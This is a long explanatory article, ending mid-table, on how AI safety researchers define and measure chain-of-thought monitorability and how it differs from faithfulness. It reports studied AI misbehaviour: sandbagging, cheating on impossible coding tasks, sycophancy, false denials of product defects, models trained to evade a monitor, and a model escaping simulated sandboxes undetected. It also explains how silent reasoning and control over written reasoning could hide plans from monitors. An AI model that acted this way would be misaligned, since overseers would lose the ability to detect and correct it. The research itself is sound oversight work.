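Computer scientists gave "monitorable" an exact meaning well before language models wrote out their reasoning. In runtime verification, one program checks another program's log of events against a rule while the other program runs. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks published a widely used definition in 2006. A rule is monitorable if every finite run can be extended to a point where the verdict is final, whatever the system does later.

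Suppose hospital software must never release a drug without a doctor's approval. This rule is monitorable because, whatever the log shows so far, an unapproved release could still occur and would prove that the software had broken the rule. Now suppose the rule is that every alarm eventually gets a response. No log can prove that the hospital has broken this rule, because an alarm that has gone unanswered for a week may still get a response tomorrow. No log can prove that the hospital has kept it either, because the next alarm may never be answered. The rule is therefore not monitorable. Adding a ten-minute deadline would make it monitorable, because a single response that took eleven minutes would prove a violation.

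The AI safety usage probably does not come from runtime verification. The 2025 position paper that popularized the word in AI safety cites nothing from that field, and "monitorable" is an obvious word for people who already talk about monitors. In runtime verification, a rule is either monitorable or not, and the definition assumes that the monitor reads each event correctly. In AI safety, monitorability is a matter of degree, and reading the evidence is the hard part. A computer scientist who moved between the fields could easily commit the jingle fallacy by assuming that the word means the same thing in both.

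Years of approved drug releases cannot prove that the next release will be approved. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that a clean chain of thought cannot prove that a model did no harmful reasoning, since the model could have done that reasoning in its activations.

### The position paper of July 2025

The paper's 41 authors included staff of competing companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Others came from AISI, non-profits that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and the University of Montreal and the University of California, Berkeley. Four experts endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

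Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. The first is necessity, meaning that a model cannot finish hard tasks without writing down intermediate results. The second is propensity, meaning that a model may write them down even on easier tasks. The medical question about dantrolene needs little reasoning, so the model that named the hint probably did so by propensity. Training could remove that tendency without making the model any worse at medicine.

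"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers happen to train models now. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in readable English, so more of this training could make the reasoning harder to read. Developers might also change the reasoning by grading it directly for brevity, style or inoffensive wording. Even if they grade only the answer, training it to look good could change the reasoning too, since the same network writes both. New designs could also let models reason at length in their activations, without writing anything.

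OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally directly graded some chains of thought during training. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This is reassuring about one accident, but it does not show how much deliberate grading a model could undergo before its reasoning became misleading.

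The paper's requests to developers were fairly flexible. If monitorability fell during training, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. If it adopted a design without readable reasoning, it might explain the decision in the system card. If grading the reasoning made a model much better aligned but slightly less monitorable, the company might reasonably accept the tradeoff. The paper took no position on whether companies should show chains of thought to users, because public attention could push companies to train models to write reasoning that looks safe.

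Korbak and colleagues were also cautious about using tests of faithfulness as proxies for monitorability. Such tests do not separate necessity from propensity, and most use simple questions and answers, whereas the dangerous cases are likely to involve long tasks. They suggested several other measurements: whether another model finds the reasoning clear, how well a model can reason without writing, whether editing the text changes the answer, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in a simulated setting. Only the last measures monitorability directly. The paper never defines "monitorability", so later writers could choose which of these things it meant.

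### Who detects what, and from what evidence?

Definitions of monitorability began to appear in December 2025, when Melody Guan and colleagues published *Monitoring Monitorability* alongside a summary, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, published its *Issue Brief*, and METR published *Early work on monitorability evaluations*. The UK government's institute, AISI, released its *Technical primer* and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on the same day, 2 December 2026, but the two define monitorability differently.

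| Source | What monitorability is | Evidence | Who detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | A monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour | Reasoning, actions, outputs or activations | A monitor, whose skill affects the result |
| Frontier Model Forum | No formal definition; tests should score the reasoning's clarity, coherence and faithfulness | Reasoning only | Nobody in particular |
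| METR | What makes AI systems easier or harder to monitor | Not only reasoning | Often another AI model |
| AISI, primer | The degree to which "we" can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended | Actions, outputs and other available evidence | "We" |
| AISI, findings | The extent to which monitors can catch a particular system | Actions and reasoning | Monitors |

If a definition of monitorability includes the monitor, switching to a better monitor counts as an improvement. OpenAI calls monitorability a "two-sided property" because it depends on both the model and whoever is reading its output. For example, a model might write its clinical reasoning in dense shorthand that a nurse can't follow but a stronger AI model can. The hospital could then raise monitorability by having the stronger model read the reasoning, without changing the model that wrote it.

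*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the word in nearly the opposite way. It says the term refers to intrinsic properties of a model, "independent of the monitor's specific capabilities", but it measures those properties mainly by how well one monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, performs. This is workable for comparing versions of a model with the same monitor, but the scores depend on both the model and the monitor, so a different monitor might rank the versions differently.

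The evidence available to the monitor matters just as much. If a model stopped writing its reasoning but its actions still revealed the behaviour, it would fail the Frontier Model Forum's tests but could do well under AISI's definitions. OpenAI has since sometimes used the term more narrowly than Guan and colleagues originally did. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the GPT-6 Astra system card describes a fall in monitorability as a fall in how much "incriminating information" the chain of thought contains. That description includes neither a monitor nor any evidence other than the chain of thought.

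The Forum and OpenAI also treat faithfulness differently. The Forum counts it among the things a monitorability test should measure. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a follow-up to the December paper, say they care about it only so far as it affects monitoring. They give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is an incomplete record of the calculation, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

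On one account, monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing (a failure of faithfulness) or because the monitor cannot understand it (a failure of legibility). This distinction is useful to developers because a better monitor may cope with shorthand but cannot read what a model never wrote. A monitorability score also cannot stand in for a faithfulness score, since a model might score low for perfectly faithful shorthand or high for an incomplete account that happened to include the one fact the monitor needed.

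### Three kinds of test

Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations, which cover 24 test environments and fall into three kinds.

Intervention tests change something in a model's situation and measure whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. They work much like the hint tests of faithfulness, with the monitor judging whether the chain of thought shows that the hint influenced the model's answer.

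Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Using a theorem isn't misbehaviour, so these tests still work on models that behave well.

Outcome-property tests use tasks where researchers can measure some property of the result independently. For instance, if a programming task is impossible to complete honestly, a model whose program passes the checks must have cheated. The monitor has to use the model's reasoning or actions to predict whether it cheated.

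These tests all avoid the difficulty of testing faithfulness, because researchers need to know only one fact about each run rather than everything that produced an answer. But each test covers only one kind of fact, so a monitor that recognises planted hints may be poor at recognising sabotage.

The tests also only work if the model sometimes shows the behaviour being monitored. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the publicly available tests to a model that generates text by diffusion rather than the usual word by word. On the only public outcome-property dataset, the model never misbehaved, so a monitor had nothing to detect. This is a good sign about the model's behaviour in that test, but it provides no evidence about its monitorability.

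### How the score works

The main score is called g-mean². It multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor does not flag. If a model follows a hint in 100 runs and does not in another 100, a monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second has rates of 0.8 and 0.9. Its score is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags no runs scores 0 × 1 = 0.

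A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other way of guessing does better, so a score of 0.25 is poor. Some papers also report the plain g-mean, which is the square root of the product. On that scale the monitor in the example scores about 0.85 and the coin scores 0.5, so readers need to check which version each paper uses before comparing results.

The score gives the two rates equal weight, which suits comparing models better than deciding whether to use one. Suppose a hint has affected 10 of 10,000 medical recommendations. The monitor with rates of 0.8 and 0.9 would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 999 others. A monitor with the rates reversed would also score 0.72, but it would catch 9 and wrongly flag 1,998. The extra false alarms may be worth it if a computer can recheck each one in a fraction of a second, but probably not if a doctor has to review them all. Korbak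 and colleagues similarly wrote that knowing a monitor's accuracy is not enough to tell whether it will prevent harm.

Intervention tests have to allow for answers that would have been the same without the intervention. In the earlier example, a hint raised the share of D answers from 20% to 50%, a total effect of 0.3. Dividing this by 0.5, the share of D answers with the hint, gives 0.6, so the hint caused at least 60% of those answers. Guan and colleagues use this ratio in their intervention score so that a monitor is not penalised for failing to link the hint to answers it didn't cause.

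The true share could be higher. It would be 100% if the hint steered the model away from D in every run where it would have chosen D anyway, and towards D in others. This is implausible for a blunt hint but less so for a subtle change to the question. Fu and colleagues point out that researchers generally cannot identify which individual outcomes an intervention caused. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted D answers therefore gets a perfect detection score even if it has missed some answers that the hint caused.

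*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different formula under almost the same name. It studies models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing each word. Its "monitorability score", taken from the MonitorBench benchmark, is the share of successful hinted runs that the monitor flags, divided by the same ratio and capped at 1. In the example, a monitor that flags 48% of the hinted D answers scores 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. A monitor that flags everything gets the maximum score of 1 because the formula doesn't penalise false alarms, whereas g-mean² would give it the lowest possible score.

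### A false drop in monitorability

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues corrected a flaw in their score. They had run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every question on which the behaviour was more common with the intervention. Even when an intervention does nothing, the behaviour will appear more common on many questions by chance. The monitor's score then drops because it didn't detect an effect that doesn't exist.

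In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, this had made monitorability seem to fall late in a long training run. Guan and colleagues inspected the samples and found that many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was right not to report sandbagging in those answers.

Their correction splits the runs at random, using 60% (18 from each condition) to decide whether a question qualifies and the rest to calculate the score. A question qualifies if the intervention increases the behaviour's rate by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the increase, a conventional threshold for ruling out chance. For example, if the behaviour appears in 4 of 18 runs without the intervention, it must appear in at least 10 of 18 with it. Scoring on separate runs prevents the same lucky result from being used both to select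 a question and to measure the effect. If fewer than 10% of questions qualify, the researchers report no score. Under this rule, the late part of the sandbagging result disappeared.

The public code includes the correction, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same two-stage method. Results from before April 2026 may not be comparable with later ones, even if they come from the same tests and have the same name.

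### What the tests found

Guan and colleagues found that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. However, monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is giving an answer to please the user.

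A later result from AISI is more worrying because monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning. Its researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped from the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

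Guan and colleagues found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. This is evidence against shortening the reasoning, but it isn't conclusive, because DiffusionGemma writes shorter chains of thought than Gemma, the ordinary model it is based on, and the two had similar monitorability.

Guan and colleagues also trained models with initial computing budgets that varied by a factor of 100. They compared small models that reasoned at length with large ones that reasoned briefly. At about the same level of ability, the small models were often easier to monitor but needed more computation to run. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because the company trained each size of model only once, and one mid-sized model did not fit the trend.

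Reinforcement learning harmed monitorability less than the position paper warned it might. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs at one company are a small sample, and OpenAI says that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

The researchers also tried questioning the model after it had answered, for instance with "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped the monitor, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought. Young's hint tests showed the same pattern, with models far more likely to mention a hint in their reasoning than in their answers. The method takes extra work only when someone has a reason to ask, so it would appeal to a hospital investigating a single wrong prescription.

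OpenAI has met part of the position paper's request. In April 2026, it promised to report monitorability results for new reasoning models for as long as monitorability remains important to its safety strategy, and it added results to the system cards of four older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, which reports lower scores than for earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September, people who co-wrote the 2025 paper were on opposite sides of an argument about the model.

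Comparisons between companies are harder because outsiders can test a monitor on a model's chain of thought only if the developer lets them read it. The Beam report compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash partly because GLM-5.3-Flash shows its reasoning in full. Beam matched it on the process tests and on one test of cheating. Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on a model that hides its reasoning.

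### Reasoning without text, and control over text

A developer can also measure two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor. No-CoT capability is how difficult a problem the model can solve without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability is how far the model can change what it writes in its reasoning when asked, for example by leaving out a particular word.

A model could escape a monitor in different ways. It might be able to plan a theft in its activations without writing the plan down. If it does need to write, it might still keep the incriminating parts out of the text, provided it can control the text well enough.

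OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports that reasoning models were mostly bad at following instructions about their own reasoning. Larger models had more control. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer and after more post-training, which is the training that follows the initial stage of learning to predict text. Some models wrote in their chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

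If a model cannot avoid a word when asked, it probably cannot hide a complicated plan either. OpenAI was concerned that models might change their reasoning when they knew they were being watched, which would make safety test results look better than they should. The inference from failing to avoid a word to being unable to hide a plan is reasonable but not certain. A model might fail to avoid a word because its training never rewarded it for doing so, and further training could add that reward.

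By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported less encouraging results on how each stage of development affects a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning and its ability to control the reasoning it writes. Models that became better at predicting text during initial training could solve more problems without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

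The November result on reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with the March finding that control falls with post-training, since reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training. The November result is only that reinforcement learning *can* increase control, so the effect may depend on the tasks and rewards. The March finding therefore no longer seems a sound basis for assuming that more training will keep making models safer to monitor.

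AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. The team measured a problem's difficulty by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model the team had tested got beyond about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models had been told to leave the content out, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do so without being told to.

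OpenAI calls the two abilities "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can control what it writes may have no reason to do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared how well 12 models could control their reasoning with their results on six of Guan and colleagues' direct tests of monitorability. It measured control by how well the models followed instructions to add something to their reasoning, change its style or leave something out. Whether more controllable models were harder to monitor depended on the instruction and the test. With only 12 models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so some of this variation may be noise. A hospital that wants to know whether its monitor would notice a misleading hint still has to test the monitor on planted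 hints.

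## What efficiency researchers found when they used both terms

Safety researchers have worried since 2025 that training models to reason briefly would make them harder to oversee. The worry was hard to confirm or dismiss while it was only about reasoning getting worse in general. Lewis-Lim and colleagues split it into two measurable questions: whether a shortened chain of thought still helps a reader predict what the model will do, and whether it still reveals that something in the prompt swayed the answer. They took the first measurement from interpretability research and the second from safety research, and the two gave different results.

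### Three ways to reward brevity

The crudest way to save tokens is to stop a model at a limit and make it answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *ThinkPrune* why this works badly. With 2,000 tokens to spend, one model used 453 of them to understand the problem and ran out before it noticed its mistake. Their alternative is to apply the limit during training. A program cuts each attempt off at *L* tokens, and the reward is

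*r* = 1 if the part before the cut contains the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

The model gradually learns to reason within the token limit. After a small model was trained with limits that fell from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, its average response on four mathematics tests shrank from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. Responses from a larger model, QwQ-32B, became roughly half as long, but its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%.

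Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. The prompt ends with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and the reward is

*r* = *c* − *α* × |*b* − *n*|

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the target length, *n* is the actual length, and *α* sets how much length matters. They used *α* = 0.0003, so a correct answer that misses its target by 500 tokens in either direction earns 0.85. The Korean company NAVER adopted this method for a commercial model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the purpose was practical and flexible deployment of models that are expensive to run.

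The group length penalty (GLP), which the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model introduced, compares attempts at the same problem with each other:

*r* = *c* + *β* × *ℓ*, based on *λ* = 0.5 − (*n* − *n*_min) / (*n*_max − *n*_min)

Here *n*_min and *n*_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, and *β* is the weight on length. For a correct answer, *ℓ* equals *λ*. For a wrong answer, *ℓ* is the lower of *λ* and 0, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus. Suppose *β* is 1 and the attempts range from 400 to 1,200 tokens. A correct answer earns 1.5 at 400 tokens and 0.5 at 1,200, while a wrong answer of 600 tokens earns 0.

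These rewards differ in when they stop favouring shorter attempts. ThinkPrune does not reward shortening an attempt that already fits the limit, and L1 even rewards a model for writing more if the target is high. GLP always favours the shorter attempts in a group, even when all of them are already short.

### Shorter reasoning and less consistent answers

Other researchers had already tested length penalties, with mixed results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Matt MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to cheat by reasoning in Chinese. In 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. Each study tried one penalty and measured only monitorability.

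Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, with each of the three methods, using about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They ran the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens (L1-Low, L1-Medium and L1-High), for 15 settings in all. They measured faithfulness with normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of a predictor's errors that the chain of thought removes. The seven tasks included predicting diabetes, heart disease and whether an employee would quit.

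Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. These five show how varied the results were. The lengths and accuracies come from a standard mathematics test.

| Model and method | Tokens, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | NSG, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 4,406 → 855 | 92% → 91% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, L1-Low | 4,406 → 347 | 92% → 68% | 29.8% → 30.6% |
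| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 5,497 → 893 | 89% → 90% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 5,050 → 3,410 | 92% → 93% | 38.4% → 38.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1-High | 5,050 → 1,422 | 92% → 67% | 38.4% → 20.3% |

The most encouraging result for efficiency researchers is in the first row, where GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning on the faithfulness tasks by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and made it slightly more useful for predicting the model. The third row is the strongest case for measuring more than accuracy, because with the same method, a smaller model kept its mathematics score but lost nearly a third of its faithfulness.

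The count of 11 makes efficiency training look somewhat worse than it is. Eight of the 11 drops came from L1, and three of those came from a single Olmo model that had learned the task badly. On the mathematics test, that model wrote fewer than half of the 3,000 tokens it was told to write and got a third of the answers wrong, so few developers would want it. The six models trained with ThinkPrune or GLP all stayed within four percentage points of their original accuracy on both mathematics and general knowledge, but three of them lost faithfulness.

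Most of the lost faithfulness came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. The original Olmo model classified every patient with a diabetic glucose level as diabetic and 99% of the others as not diabetic, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. Under L1-Medium, it diagnosed diabetes in 91% of its answers about patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half of those about prediabetic patients, and a quarter of those about patients with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor. NSG on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, because knowing that the model relies on glucose helps very little in predicting its answers if those for prediabetic patients are almost random.

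Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated how much of each loss came from inconsistency by asking every question ten times and calculating the highest NSG that any explanation could reach. For Qwen3-4B with GLP, this ceiling fell from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original reasoning had reached about half of its ceiling. If the new reasoning had reached the same share of the lower ceiling, NSG would have fallen by about 7.6 points, roughly four fifths of the actual loss. By this method, inconsistency explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. Across all 15, the change in NSG had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length.

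Whether the Olmo model became less faithful depends on the definition. It may not have under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because the text about glucose may have described the model's reasoning as accurately as before. But the text had become less useful for prediction, and NSG measures that usefulness. Someone who read only that "faithfulness fell" might conclude that the model had started to hide its reasons.

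Some of the loss did come from the text. When a small change to the patient's description changed the model's answer, reading the chain of thought lowered predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points even for the original models. For the trained models, accuracy fell another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. Readers most need an explanation in these cases because they show which details decide the answer.

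### Most influences stayed visible

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability with the intervention tests and g-mean² score that Guan and colleagues had developed at OpenAI, including the April 2026 correction. The monitor read only the chain of thought.

One set of prompts tested for sycophancy, which here means shifting an answer to suit the user. The prompts either gave the user's views in a short profile or included material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Even the shortest usually began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

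The other set used medical questions with an added sentence claiming that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on this set, but L1-Low lost more than 0.2 on all three models, falling from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The amount by which training had shortened a model's reasoning predicted these losses better than the reasoning's final length did. Olmo3-7B under L1-Low wrote more reasoning than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A minimum length, such as 500 tokens, would therefore be a poor safeguard. A developer would do better to compare the length of each model's reasoning with that of its earlier version.

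The shortened texts hid the influence of the medical hints in two ways. Qwen3-8B under L1-Low often stopped mentioning the hints. Among its responses that gave the hinted answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the hint, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B kept mentioning the hint but increasingly presented it as support for a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The monitor's instructions classed such cases as failures to reveal the hint's influence, although a simple search for mentions would have counted them as successes.

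Monitorability also doesn't measure how often the hint works. The sentence about what most doctors diagnose raised the chance of the wrong answer by 25 percentage points in the original Olmo model and by 39 points after GLP training. A hospital could therefore have more bad recommendations to catch even if its monitor worked nearly as well as before.

### What one word would have hidden

Qwen3-8B under L1-Low, the brief model from the medical example at the start, kept its faithfulness score but became much worse at revealing medical hints. Olmo3-7B under the L1 settings lost almost half its faithfulness but still revealed sycophancy about as well as before. Averaging everything into a single score for "good reasoning text" would have made both models look moderately damaged, even though a doctor would need a different safeguard for each.

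The risk is real because some researchers already use one word for both properties. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* defines monitorability in its abstract as the degree to which a chain of thought "faithfully and informatively reflects internal computation". Under that definition, there is no single answer to whether brevity harms monitorability for either of these models.

The result may not hold for larger models or more serious misbehaviour. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and trained only on mathematics. Both kinds of influence came from text in the prompt, which a model can acknowledge in one sentence. A plan to sabotage a long project might take pages to write out, and a length penalty might remove more of it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a hidden harmful goal while doing ordinary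 work. In preliminary experiments, however, even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough to be evaluated.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If training can damage monitorability, it may also repair it. The obvious approach is to reward a model whenever a monitor reads it correctly. Fu and colleagues tried a version of this along with two other methods, and scores generally improved. The danger is that the model learns to satisfy one particular monitor.

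Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) avoid using a monitor in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They reward a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output, using the same mutual information that neuroscientists use to ask what a group of neurons reveals about a picture. The model attempts each prompt *x* several times, and each attempt has some reasoning *z* and an output *o*. The reward is

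*r* = (1 / length of *o*) × [log *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log(average of *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*′) over all the attempts' reasoning *z*′)]

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 0.3, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.3, or about 0.98. If the reasoning were so generic that the answer was equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0.

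Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalise the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs than before, because a model could otherwise score well by inventing a private code.

They tried this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded.

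| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A length penalty (GPT-OSS-120B) | Judged quality of the reasoning, originally 3.79 out of 4 | 3.48 | 56% of the loss recovered |
| Training to evade a monitor (Qwen2.5-7B) | Share of cheating programs the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Invented documents about a monitor and the threat of shutdown (GPT-OSS-120B) | Share of false denials of product defects the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

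The customer-support result in the last row is impressive. The coding result is more modest than it looks, since the monitor still missed most of the cheating. It also wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest programs, and the two error rates together give a g-mean² of about 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. Training for informative reasoning changed what the model did as well as what it disclosed. The model cheated in 27% of its programs instead of 86%, mostly because it now wrote reasoning that led to honest code.

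In the first row, "monitorability" has a different meaning. An AI judge rated whether each chain of thought was understandable and contained all the steps needed to reach the output, but no monitor had to detect anything. The 56% is therefore not comparable with Lewis-Lim and colleagues' scores, although both papers study length penalties and use the same word.

The method also helped a model that had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, a monitor predicted whether the model's response would be safe with 75% accuracy, up from 64%, while the average chain of thought shrank from 482 tokens to 429. Anwar and colleagues also found signs that faithfulness had improved, though not on every measure.

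In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues showed that monitoring requires the reasoning and output to share some information, but that this is not sufficient because the monitor also has to extract it. It is unknown whether the gains would survive further training or hold up against a model that is trying to evade detection.

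### The monitorability tax

The "monitorability tax" that OpenAI describes can include a slight loss of ability as well as extra computation. Both can be understood as an exchange rate: how much computation or performance a developer gives up for a given amount of oversight.

In an invented example, a hospital handles 10,000 cases, and a misleading hint affects 10 of them. The monitor catches 5 of the 10 with a model that reasons briefly and 8 with one that reasons longer, which costs one cent more per case. The hospital pays an extra $100 for three more catches, or about $33 each, which is cheap if each one prevents a patient from receiving the wrong drug.

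The repair experiment on the shortened GPT-OSS-120B gives real rates because restoring the reasoning used some of the tokens the length penalty had saved.

| Test | Token savings given up | Lost monitorability recovered | Recovered per 1% given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 19.8% | 56.3% | 2.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 17.8% | 42.4% | 2.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27.5% | 23.6% | 0.9% |

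A developer could get a rate of roughly 1 without a new method by sending some questions to the original model and the rest to the brief one. The repair did better than this on the first two tests and slightly worse on the third. Anwar and colleagues also report that simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive in this experiment, though not in the others.

The tax is sometimes zero or close to it. GLP on Qwen3-8B saved most of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy or faithfulness, and in the HarmBench result, monitoring improved with shorter text. Using more tokens does not always help, either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that letting models use longer contexts during training may reduce the gain in monitorability, even when performance improves. Developers therefore have to measure the tax for each model and task.

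Outsiders can't do this for unreleased models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence of how monitorability varies with a model's design and training, so that others can judge what the companies are giving up for performance. OpenAI has a particular reason to track the rate, since its researchers call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases.

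### Aims or only measurements?

The exchange between these communities meets the main test of a trading zone. Researchers at the University of Sheffield and the drug company AstraZeneca took a specific score, with its code, from a safety team at OpenAI and used it to get a result that wasn't settled in advance. In return, safety researchers learned that their warning about brevity held for heavy compression of medical reasoning but mostly didn't hold for sycophancy.

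It is less clear that the oversight aims spread along with the score. Lewis-Lim and colleagues clearly care about oversight, but they tested methods that others had designed to save tokens. Following Hou and colleagues, they also used old competition problems to choose which version of each model to keep. They measured faithfulness and monitorability only afterwards, so neither influenced the training.

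Anwar and colleagues made monitorability a goal of training. Two of the four researchers work at Qualcomm AI Research, part of a chip company, and a third did this work there. The fourth is David Krueger, the computer scientist who had collected safety researchers' reasons for not publishing in the usual places. Their paper is good evidence that efficiency and safety researchers can share this goal when they work together, but only weak evidence that efficiency researchers would adopt it on their own. Stronger evidence would be an efficiency team rejecting a concise, accurate model because a monitor could no longer tell what had influenced its answers.

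## When evidence for one term is taken as evidence for the other

Measuring faithfulness and monitorability separately takes extra work, so it is tempting to measure one and assume the other. The assumption is usually part of a longer argument:

1. People can read the model's reasoning.
2. Therefore the reasoning is faithful.
3. Therefore a monitor can use it to detect bad behaviour.
4. Therefore somebody is overseeing the system.

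Hardly anyone defends all of this, but the individual steps are common. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Barez and colleagues in which about a quarter of papers on chains of thought treated written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable. It also describes a 2025 monitorability score, by Austin Meek and colleagues, in which faithfulness is one of two components. Even Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who found that the two properties diverged, begin their paper by saying that monitoring is reliable only if the chain of thought is faithful.

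Li and colleagues object that researchers count progress on faithfulness as progress on monitorability, or the reverse, without checking. They don't accuse anyone of believing that faithful reasoning must be monitorable.

### Four properties and four kinds of access

They separate four properties that the argument runs together.

| Property | Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer read some form of the reasoning? | Access to the text |
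| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation that produced the answer? | The activations contain the stated step, and that content affects the answer |
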